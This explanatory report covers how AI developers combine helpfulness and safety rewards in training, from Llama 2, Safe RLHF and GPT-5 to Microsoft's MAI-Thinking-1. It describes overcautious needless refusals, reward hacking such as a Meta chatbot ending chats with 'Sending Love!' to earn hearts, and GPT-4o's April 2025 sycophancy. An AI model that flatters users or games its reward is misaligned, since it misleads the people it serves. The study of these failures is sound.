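### Inside reward models

A single reward model trained on both helpfulness and harmlessness merges the two objectives before any of these detectors can compare them. Tanwar and Atanasova (2026) studied what happens inside such models in *Understanding Helpfulness and Harmless Tension in Reward Models*. They trained 54 small reward models, based on GPT-2 and SmolLM2, on helpfulness data, harmlessness data or both.

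When a dangerous request called for a refusal, the harmlessness models preferred the refusal in 95.8% of cases, the helpfulness models in 0.2% and the mixed models in 41.6%. When a request only sounded dangerous and should have been answered, the harmlessness models preferred the answer in 5.8% of cases, the helpfulness models in 91.4% and the mixed models in 63.9%. A policy trained on the mixed score would often receive the wrong signal on both kinds of prompt, and nothing in the score would indicate that two objectives were involved.

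Tanwar and Atanasova then looked for the neurons behind each objective. They selected the 10% with the highest average activation on that objective's data and ablated them by setting their output to zero. Ablating the harmlessness neurons in the harmlessness models lowered accuracy on safety tests by 12 points and slightly raised it on helpfulness tests. Ablating the helpfulness neurons in the helpfulness models lowered accuracy on helpfulness tests by 7 points and raised it on safety tests by about 5.

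They conclude that each set of neurons supports its own objective and often suppresses the other. A simpler explanation is that the ablation made the models more random. On tests with two responses, where guessing scores 50%, nearly every change moved accuracy towards 50%. For example, the harmlessness models' accuracy rose from 5.8% to 32.8% on requests that deserved an answer and fell from 98.7% to 71.2% on requests that deserved a refusal. Added randomness would produce this improvement on the opposing objective even if the ablated neurons suppressed nothing.

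Of all the neurons in either set, about 50% were in both, compared with 30% when neurons were selected at random within the same layers. In the mixed models, ablating the shared neurons lowered accuracy by 10.0 points on safety tests and 4.4 points on helpfulness tests, while ablating the neurons specific to one objective lowered it by at most 1.2 points. Part of this difference arises because the shared set is about twice as large as either specific set.

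Tanwar and Atanasova tested whether the shared neurons serve both objectives in the same way by copying the neurons' activations from the helpfulness and harmlessness models into the mixed model. They scored a test +1 if both copies changed the result in the same direction and −1 if they changed it in opposite directions. On safety tests, the average was −0.50, compared with +0.38 for randomly chosen neurons. This is the best evidence that the objectives compete for the same neurons. The effect was very small on helpfulness tests, where the average was −0.04, compared with +0.09 for random neurons.

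The study doesn't test a remedy, but keeping a separate reward model for each objective, as DeepSeek did for helpfulness and safety, at least leaves two scores to compare.

### What false alarms cost

Any noisy reward will sometimes disagree with the others by chance. If $K$ rewards are unrelated and each is equally likely to favour either response in a pair, they all agree on only $2^{1-K}$ of pairs, or half with two rewards and an eighth with four. The same formula gives the share of responses that pass GD²PO's hard filter if the signs of their standardised rewards are independent. This may be why the softer filter did better with three rewards. Xu and colleagues' test and the hard filter both discard the whole example over even a tiny disagreement.

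False alarms matter less for PCGrad, because it removes only the opposing part of a gradient. If the cosine between two gradients is −0.05, the projection shortens each by about 0.1%. PCGrad's main drawback is the extra computation, which it requires whether or not the objectives conflict. A false alarm from Paunova's prompt classifier, by contrast, changes the weights for every response to the prompt.

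### Detection or a priority?

All these detectors can find a disagreement between correctness and brevity, but none can determine that A should rank above C. The tests by Xu and colleagues and by Liu and colleagues give the same result if the two rewards swap places. MGDA and GAPO distinguish objectives only by the lengths and directions of their gradients, which don't indicate how much each objective matters. In RACO, the developer's weights set the priorities.

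Detection also misses one of the most harmful cases, when every answer in a group is wrong. Correctness then gives no signal for brevity to conflict with, so GD²PO keeps all the responses and gives short guesses the full brevity reward. A gradient method finds no conflict either, because correctness contributes no gradient on that prompt. A gate that gives the brevity reward only to correct answers prevents the problem and doesn't require detection.

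None of the experiments with these detectors compared them with a gate, so the results don't show that detection works better than setting a clear priority. Detection is more useful when neither objective should always take priority, as with the quality and brevity of a summary. It can then direct training towards responses that are better in both respects.

A detector can also be useful even if it doesn't change the update. Liu and colleagues recorded the share of conflicted responses throughout training. In some tool-calling runs, conflicts were concentrated early in training, while those between helpfulness and safety persisted. A developer who sees conflicts persist has reason to suspect that more training won't resolve them, and that someone has to decide which objective should take priority.

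## How do released models combine safety with helpfulness, and what has gone wrong?

A model that refused every request would be safe but useless, so developers can't train for safety alone. A few companies have published rules they use to balance safety with helpfulness, though none has published everything. Meta published the full formula for Llama 2 in 2023. OpenAI has published the reward it used on safety-related prompts for GPT-5, but not that reward's weight relative to the others. Microsoft has published some of the weights for MAI-Thinking-1, but not those within the safety reward.

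### Llama 2's switch between two scores

Meta trained one reward model for helpfulness and another for safety, both with scores between 0 and 1. According to *Llama 2* (2023), training used only one of the two scores for each response:

$$R_c=\begin{cases}R_s & \text{if the prompt has a safety tag or } R_s<0.15\\ R_h & \text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

The developers tagged prompts that might elicit unsafe responses. The reward $R$ was the safety score $R_s$ if the prompt was tagged or if $R_s$ was below 0.15. Otherwise, it was the helpfulness score $R_h$. The developers then stretched the reward with the function $\log(R/(1-R))$ and standardised it, which made training more stable and kept the reward in balance with the KL penalty.

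On Meta's safety test set, 89% of the responses below the threshold were unsafe, but only 55% of the unsafe responses were below it. If the rates are similar for ordinary prompts, almost half of the unsafe responses to untagged prompts received their full helpfulness score. The method therefore relied heavily on the tags to keep unsafe responses from being rewarded for helpfulness.

On a tagged prompt, helpfulness doesn't count, so a bare refusal gets the same reward as an equally safe answer that helps the user. On an untagged prompt, an unsafe response can outrank a safe one. For example, a response with a safety score of 0.14 gets a reward of 0.14, while a perfectly safe response with a helpfulness score of 0.05 gets 0.05. A gate with a fixed penalty, such as Paunova's −5, avoids this as long as no safe response can score below the penalty.

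### A limit on average harm

Dai, Pan and colleagues (2023), in *Safe RLHF*, treated safety as a limit instead of a reward. They trained a reward model $R$ for helpfulness and a cost model $C$ for harm, in which a positive cost means that a response is unsafe. Training maximises the average reward subject to a limit on the average cost:

$$\max_\theta\ \mathbb{E}[R(x,y)]\quad\text{subject to}\quad J_C=\mathbb{E}[C(x,y)]+d\le 0.$$

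The constant $d$ sets how strict the limit is. With $d=3$, the average cost must be −3 or lower.

The standard way to solve such a problem is to add the cost to the objective with a weight $\lambda$, called a Lagrange multiplier, and to adjust this weight during training. In effect, each response scores $(R-\lambda C)/(1+\lambda)$. A moving average of recent costs provides the estimate of $J_C$, and the multiplier changes by

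$$\ln\lambda\leftarrow\ln\lambda+\alpha\,\lambda\,J_C .$$

In their third round of training, Dai and colleagues used $d=3$ and $\alpha=0.04$ and started from $\lambda=1$. Suppose the average cost is then −1. The average response is safe, but the average cost is 2 above the limit of −3, so $\ln\lambda$ rises from 0 to 0.08 and $\lambda$ to 1.08. The cost's share of the total weight rises from 50% to 52%. If the average cost stayed at −1, $\lambda$ would pass 2 after seven updates. If the average cost were −5, $\lambda$ would fall to 0.92, and training would put more weight on helpfulness.

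Between updates, this is an ordinary weighted sum. In the mathematics example, a developer could maximise correctness while allowing at most half the responses to be long. While the model stays well within that limit, $\lambda$ shrinks towards zero and A, B, C and D score almost 1, 1, 0 and 0. If the model exceeds the limit for long enough to push $\lambda$ up to 1, they score 0, 0.5, 0 and −0.5, and A ties with C again. As in *JudgePanel*, the weight depends on a target the developer has chosen.

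Dai and colleagues compared Safe RLHF with seven fixed weights on the cost, from 0.01 to 100. Weights of 0.5 or less and of 5 or more improved one objective at the expense of the other. Weights of 1 and 2 did better, but GPT-4 still judged the results worse than Safe RLHF's. Over three rounds of Safe RLHF, the share of harmful responses fell from 53.1% to 2.5%, and human judges also found the model more helpful. The multiplier doesn't account for all of that drop, because each round also used new preference data, and the later rounds added prompts researchers had written to provoke unsafe answers.

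### When safe answers offset unsafe ones

Dai and colleagues first required every response to meet the limit, then applied it only to the average because they considered the original condition too hard to enforce with reinforcement learning. Peng, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *Enhancing Safety in Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback via Rectified Policy Optimization*, show that a model can meet the average limit while still giving unsafe responses. If it answers two prompts with costs of −10 and 5, the average of −2.5 meets a limit of zero, although the second answer is unsafe. They call this "safety compensation". A gate judges each response separately, so the very safe first answer could not make up for the second.

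RePO replaces the cost $C$ with $\max(C,0)$, so training rewards a safe response only for helpfulness, not for being even safer. An unsafe response keeps some credit for helpfulness, which a gate would remove, but also receives a penalty, scaled by a multiplier that can only rise.

The table shows their results. The second-last column uses the cost model from training, and the last uses GPT-4 as an independent judge.

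| Model and training | Change in helpfulness | Average cost | Safe (cost model) | Safe (GPT-4) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alpaca-7B, untrained | – | 6.24 | 44.0% | 23.7% |
| Alpaca-7B, Safe RLHF | −0.71 | −12.50 | 90.6% | 51.2% |
| Alpaca-7B, RePO | +1.01 | −13.85 | 96.1% | 72.0% |
| Llama-3.2-3B, untrained | – | 7.51 | 41.6% | 22.0% |
| Llama-3.2-3B, Safe RLHF | −1.20 | −6.92 | 76.7% | 45.9% |
| Llama-3.2-3B, RePO | +0.16 | −12.43 | 91.5% | 68.6% |

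With Safe RLHF, the Llama model's average cost was far below zero, yet the same cost model rated 23% of its responses unsafe, because safe responses compensated for unsafe ones in the average. It is less clear how much of RePO's advantage comes from judging each response separately. RePO's multiplier never falls, which also maintains the pressure for safety longer, and a stricter limit on Safe RLHF's average cost might have closed part of the gap. But more pressure alone would not explain why RePO's models were also more helpful.

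Later work has tried other ways to strengthen the limit. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints* (2025) points out that Safe RLHF does not formally guarantee that the trained model will meet even its limit on average cost, and offers a version that meets this limit with high probability. *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* (2026) describes another successor that constrains the whole distribution of costs instead of the average.

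### OpenAI's product of helpfulness and safety

OpenAI used to train its models to comply with a request or refuse it, depending on what the user seemed to intend. *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (Yuan, Sriskandarajah et al., 2025) gives an example of how brittle this was. When OpenAI's o3 model was asked for the electrical specifications needed to ignite a pyrotechnic charge from a distance, it answered in full if the question read like an engineering exercise, but refused if the same request was worded slightly more suspiciously.

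For GPT-5, OpenAI replaced this with a reward that depends on what the response contains. On safety-related prompts, the reward is

$$r=h\cdot s,$$

where $h$ is a score for helpfulness and $s$ a score for safety, both between 0 and 1. Severity enters through $s$. A response that fully complies with OpenAI's policy gets 1, a severe or definite violation gets 0, and a minor or borderline violation gets something in between.

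The helpfulness score is high if the response does what the user asked, or if it helps indirectly, for example by explaining a refusal and offering a safe alternative. Without credit for indirect help, a refusal would score zero for helpfulness. Because the reward multiplies the helpfulness and safety scores, the refusal would then earn zero overall, the same as a dangerous response.

Before reinforcement learning, supervised training teaches the model three kinds of response: a direct answer, a general answer without operational detail, and a refusal that points to alternatives. The method's description omits how OpenAI combined $r$ with its rewards for other tasks.

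Yuan and colleagues tested the approach by training two versions of a model similar to o4-mini that differed only in their safety training. A reasoning model graded four responses to each of about 9,000 safety-related prompts from ChatGPT. The version trained with the new approach was safer on ambiguous requests and about as safe on clearly benign or malicious ones. On a helpfulness scale from 1 to 4, its safe responses scored slightly higher for benign and ambiguous requests and more than one point higher for malicious ones.

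The scale favours the new method on malicious requests, because a bare refusal scores 1 and a refusal with useful alternatives scores up to 3. The human evaluation is therefore better evidence. Reviewers who hadn't seen OpenAI's policy compared responses to 2,000 prompts about illicit behaviour. They rated 90% of the new version's responses safe, compared with 87% for the refusal-trained version. They found the new version more helpful in 53% of comparisons and less helpful in 30%.

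The differences between GPT-5 and o3 were larger. GPT-5 was safer by 9 percentage points on ambiguous requests and by 10 on malicious ones. On 620 prompts related to biological risks, 14.7% of GPT-5's unsafe responses were moderately or highly harmful, compared with 42.7% of o3's. But the two models also differ in architecture, data and general ability, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of the safety training.

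Even the controlled test doesn't show that multiplying the two scores is the best rule. The new version had different supervised training as well as a different reward, and it was compared with refusal training, not with a gate or a weighted sum of the same scores.

### Microsoft's weighted sum for reasoning

Microsoft AI's *MAI-Thinking-1*, a technical report from June 2026, gives more detail than most. The reward has the same overall form in every part of the training:

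$$R=R_{\text{task}}+0.5\,R_{\text{lang}}-0.25\,R_{\text{len}}.$$

The language term starts at 1 and loses 0.005 for each non-English word in the model's reasoning, down to zero. DeepSeek used a similar reward for readability, but Microsoft added its own because mixed-language reasoning tended to accompany instability in training. The length term is

$$R_{\text{len}}=\rho\cdot\frac{\text{length of the response}}{\text{maximum length}},$$

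where $\rho$ is the share of attempts at the problem that succeed. Long answers therefore cost more on easy problems than on hard ones. In the last stage, when responses could reach 128,000 tokens, Microsoft removed the length penalty.

For mathematics, where a right answer scores 1 and a wrong one 0, these weights are small enough that every right answer still outscores every wrong one. Microsoft trained only on problems with a success rate between 10% and 80%, so the length penalty was at most 0.25 × 0.8 = 0.2. The length penalty and the language term together could shift a score by at most 0.7.

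The filter also removes the two situations in which earlier schemes did harm. It drops groups where every answer is wrong, so the model can't learn to guess from them. It also prevents the problem that Vollmer found in groups where most answers are right. If all answers have the same language score, the longest possible correct answer scores $1-0.25\rho$ before the language term, and the group's average is at most $\rho$. The long answer can therefore fall below the average only if $\rho$ exceeds 0.8, the filter's cutoff.

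### Unsafe answers and needless refusals in one reward

Microsoft sorts safety-related prompts into harmful ones, which call for a full or partial refusal, and borderline ones, which the model should answer. For these prompts, the task reward itself combines three scores from judge models, which assess whether the response complies with the safety policy, engages with the request as much as it should, and has a suitable tone. The engagement score penalises both needless refusals and compliance with severe requests.

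If the first judge finds a violation, the response gets the minimum reward, whatever its other scores. Otherwise, it gets a weighted mixture of the judges' scores and a general reward model's score. A needless refusal passes the gate but loses points on engagement, so it normally ranks below a good answer and above an unsafe one.

Microsoft AI explains the gate with an audit of its own data. The reward model scores responses from 1 to 5, and it gave at least 3 to 87.8% of the responses that violated the policy. With a weighted average, such responses could keep a positive reward. The audit shows why safety needed a separate check, but Microsoft's account of the reward doesn't include a training run without the gate.

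Microsoft AI's public announcement, *Introducing MAI Thinking 1*, describes a single reward that counts both unsafe compliance and needless refusal as defects, combined according to the severity of the potential harm. The technical report gives no numerical scale for severity. Its gate depends on a yes-or-no judgement, and severity mainly determines how far the model should engage with a request.

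The table uses invented scores to compare the published rules on four responses to an ambiguous request. The Llama 2 columns leave out the final rescaling, and the gate column uses helpfulness in place of Microsoft's undisclosed mixture.

| Response | Helpful | Safe | Llama 2, tagged | Llama 2, untagged | OpenAI's product | Gate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full instructions | 0.9 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
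| Overview with slightly too much detail | 0.9 | 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.9 | 0.63 | 0 |
| General overview | 0.6 | 1 | 1 | 0.6 | 0.60 | 0.6 |
| Bare refusal | 0.05 | 1 | 1 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.05 |

Multiplying the helpfulness and safety scores, as OpenAI does, gives the response with too much detail a slightly higher reward, because its extra helpfulness outweighs a minor violation. Only a safety score of zero rules a response out. The gate excludes both violations, but it treats a minor one the same as a dangerous one, and a response that the compliance judge wrongly flags loses its whole reward.

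### Rewards that wait for a tie

For other prompts, Microsoft uses a rule it calls lexicographic. A secondary reward counts only when all the responses in a rollout group have the same primary reward. In the mathematics example, correctness differs within the group, so brevity does not count. A and B get an advantage of +1, and C and D get −1.

Responses also tie when they all fail, and the lexicographic rule then has the same weakness as PAPO. It can reinforce a quick guess, or the best-written of several equally unsafe responses. Microsoft uses a gate for safety, which avoids the problem, and applies the lexicographic rule to instruction following, where a well-written failure does less damage.

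Microsoft also reduces conflicts by training separate models. It trained one for science and competitive programming, one for software and tool use, and one for helpfulness and safety, then taught a single model to imitate all three. A short final stage of reinforcement learning improved safety, style and the handling of needless refusals. That stage had to include some science and programming problems, because without them the model's reasoning slowly got worse.

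Reflection AI's *Beam Model Technical Report* (November 2026) also describes merging separately trained experts. Beam, an open-weight model, refuses or redirects 88.9% of harmful requests and complies with 81.5% of harmless ones. Reflection AI reports that no other open-weight model on the Pareto front refuses or redirects more harmful requests. The other models on the front comply with more harmless requests but also with more harmful ones, which puts Beam at the cautious end.

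Other developers have disclosed less about their formulas. Yuan and colleagues cite Anthropic's February 2025 system card for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which reports a preference for responses that comply with policy and are more helpful. They note that this balances the two aims without an explicit formula.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

The best-known failure involved a reward for pleasing users. On 25 April 2025, OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o, then the model behind ChatGPT, that made it noticeably sycophantic. It flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive decisions. By 27 April, OpenAI had judged this behaviour unacceptable and changed the model's system prompt. It began restoring the previous version the next day.

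OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the update combined several changes, including better use of feedback, memory and newer data. One change added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. In the company's "early assessment", each change had looked beneficial on its own, but together they weakened the primary reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check. OpenAI thinks the ratings probably amplified the problem, because users sometimes prefer responses that agree with them.

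Changes that pass separate tests can fail together. Suppose an honest answer leads a flattering one by 0.4 on the primary reward, and two new rewards each favour the flattering answer by 0.25. The honest answer still leads by 0.15 if either new reward is added alone, but the flattering answer leads by 0.10 if both are added, so training then favours the flattering answer. The actual mechanism may have been different, since OpenAI identifies only the ratings as a new reward, and memory and newer data could have affected the model in other ways.

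OpenAI's tests didn't catch the problem. Its standard evaluations looked good, but none of those required before release measured sycophancy. Some expert testers thought the model felt slightly off, but users in a small trial seemed to like it, and OpenAI gave more weight to the trial. Such trials measure, among other things, how often users give thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. A model trained to earn good ratings should do well on that measure even if its answers have become worse, so the trial was a poor check on this reward.

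The case shows that combining rewards can go wrong in a major product even when the developer has tested the parts. OpenAI published neither the reward weights nor a comparison of models trained with and without the new reward, so outsiders can't tell whether the ratings alone would have caused the problem or whether a smaller weight would have prevented it. It is also unclear whether a gate would have helped, because a gate needs a score for the behaviour it blocks, and OpenAI had no sycophancy test in its release process.

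### A controlled test of user reactions

Meta has published a comparison of reward weights, which is missing from the GPT-4o case, though for a different model and signal. In *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, Han, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained a reward model to predict whether users of Meta's chatbot would react to a response with a heart. About 0.1% of responses received one. They then trained three versions of a 70-billion-parameter Llama 3 model that differed only in the weight on this reward (0, 0.1 or 0.3). The weights on helpfulness and safety stayed at 0.7 and 0.3.

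In a trial with at least a million prompts per version, the smaller weight raised the rate of heart reactions by 9.7% and the larger one by 28%. The model's tone became more positive and bubbly. With strong optimisation, it also learned to end conversations with lines like "Bye! Sending Love!", which earned hearts but didn't help users.

Helpfulness scores fell slightly at a weight of 0.1 and more at 0.3, while safety scores fell by a similar amount at both weights. Han and colleagues nevertheless summarise the result as an increase in positive reactions "while maintaining helpfulness and safety".

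The experiment shows that adding a reward for users' approval can lower the scores that the other rewards are meant to protect, even when the weights on those rewards stay the same. It doesn't measure sycophancy, so it can't confirm OpenAI's explanation. In Meta's data, approval and helpfulness mostly rose together, but approval and safety tended to conflict. Users rarely give a heart to a refusal, so the reward model learned to give even appropriate refusals lower scores. Filtering such examples out of its training data barely helped, and the researchers relied on the separate safety reward to correct the bias.
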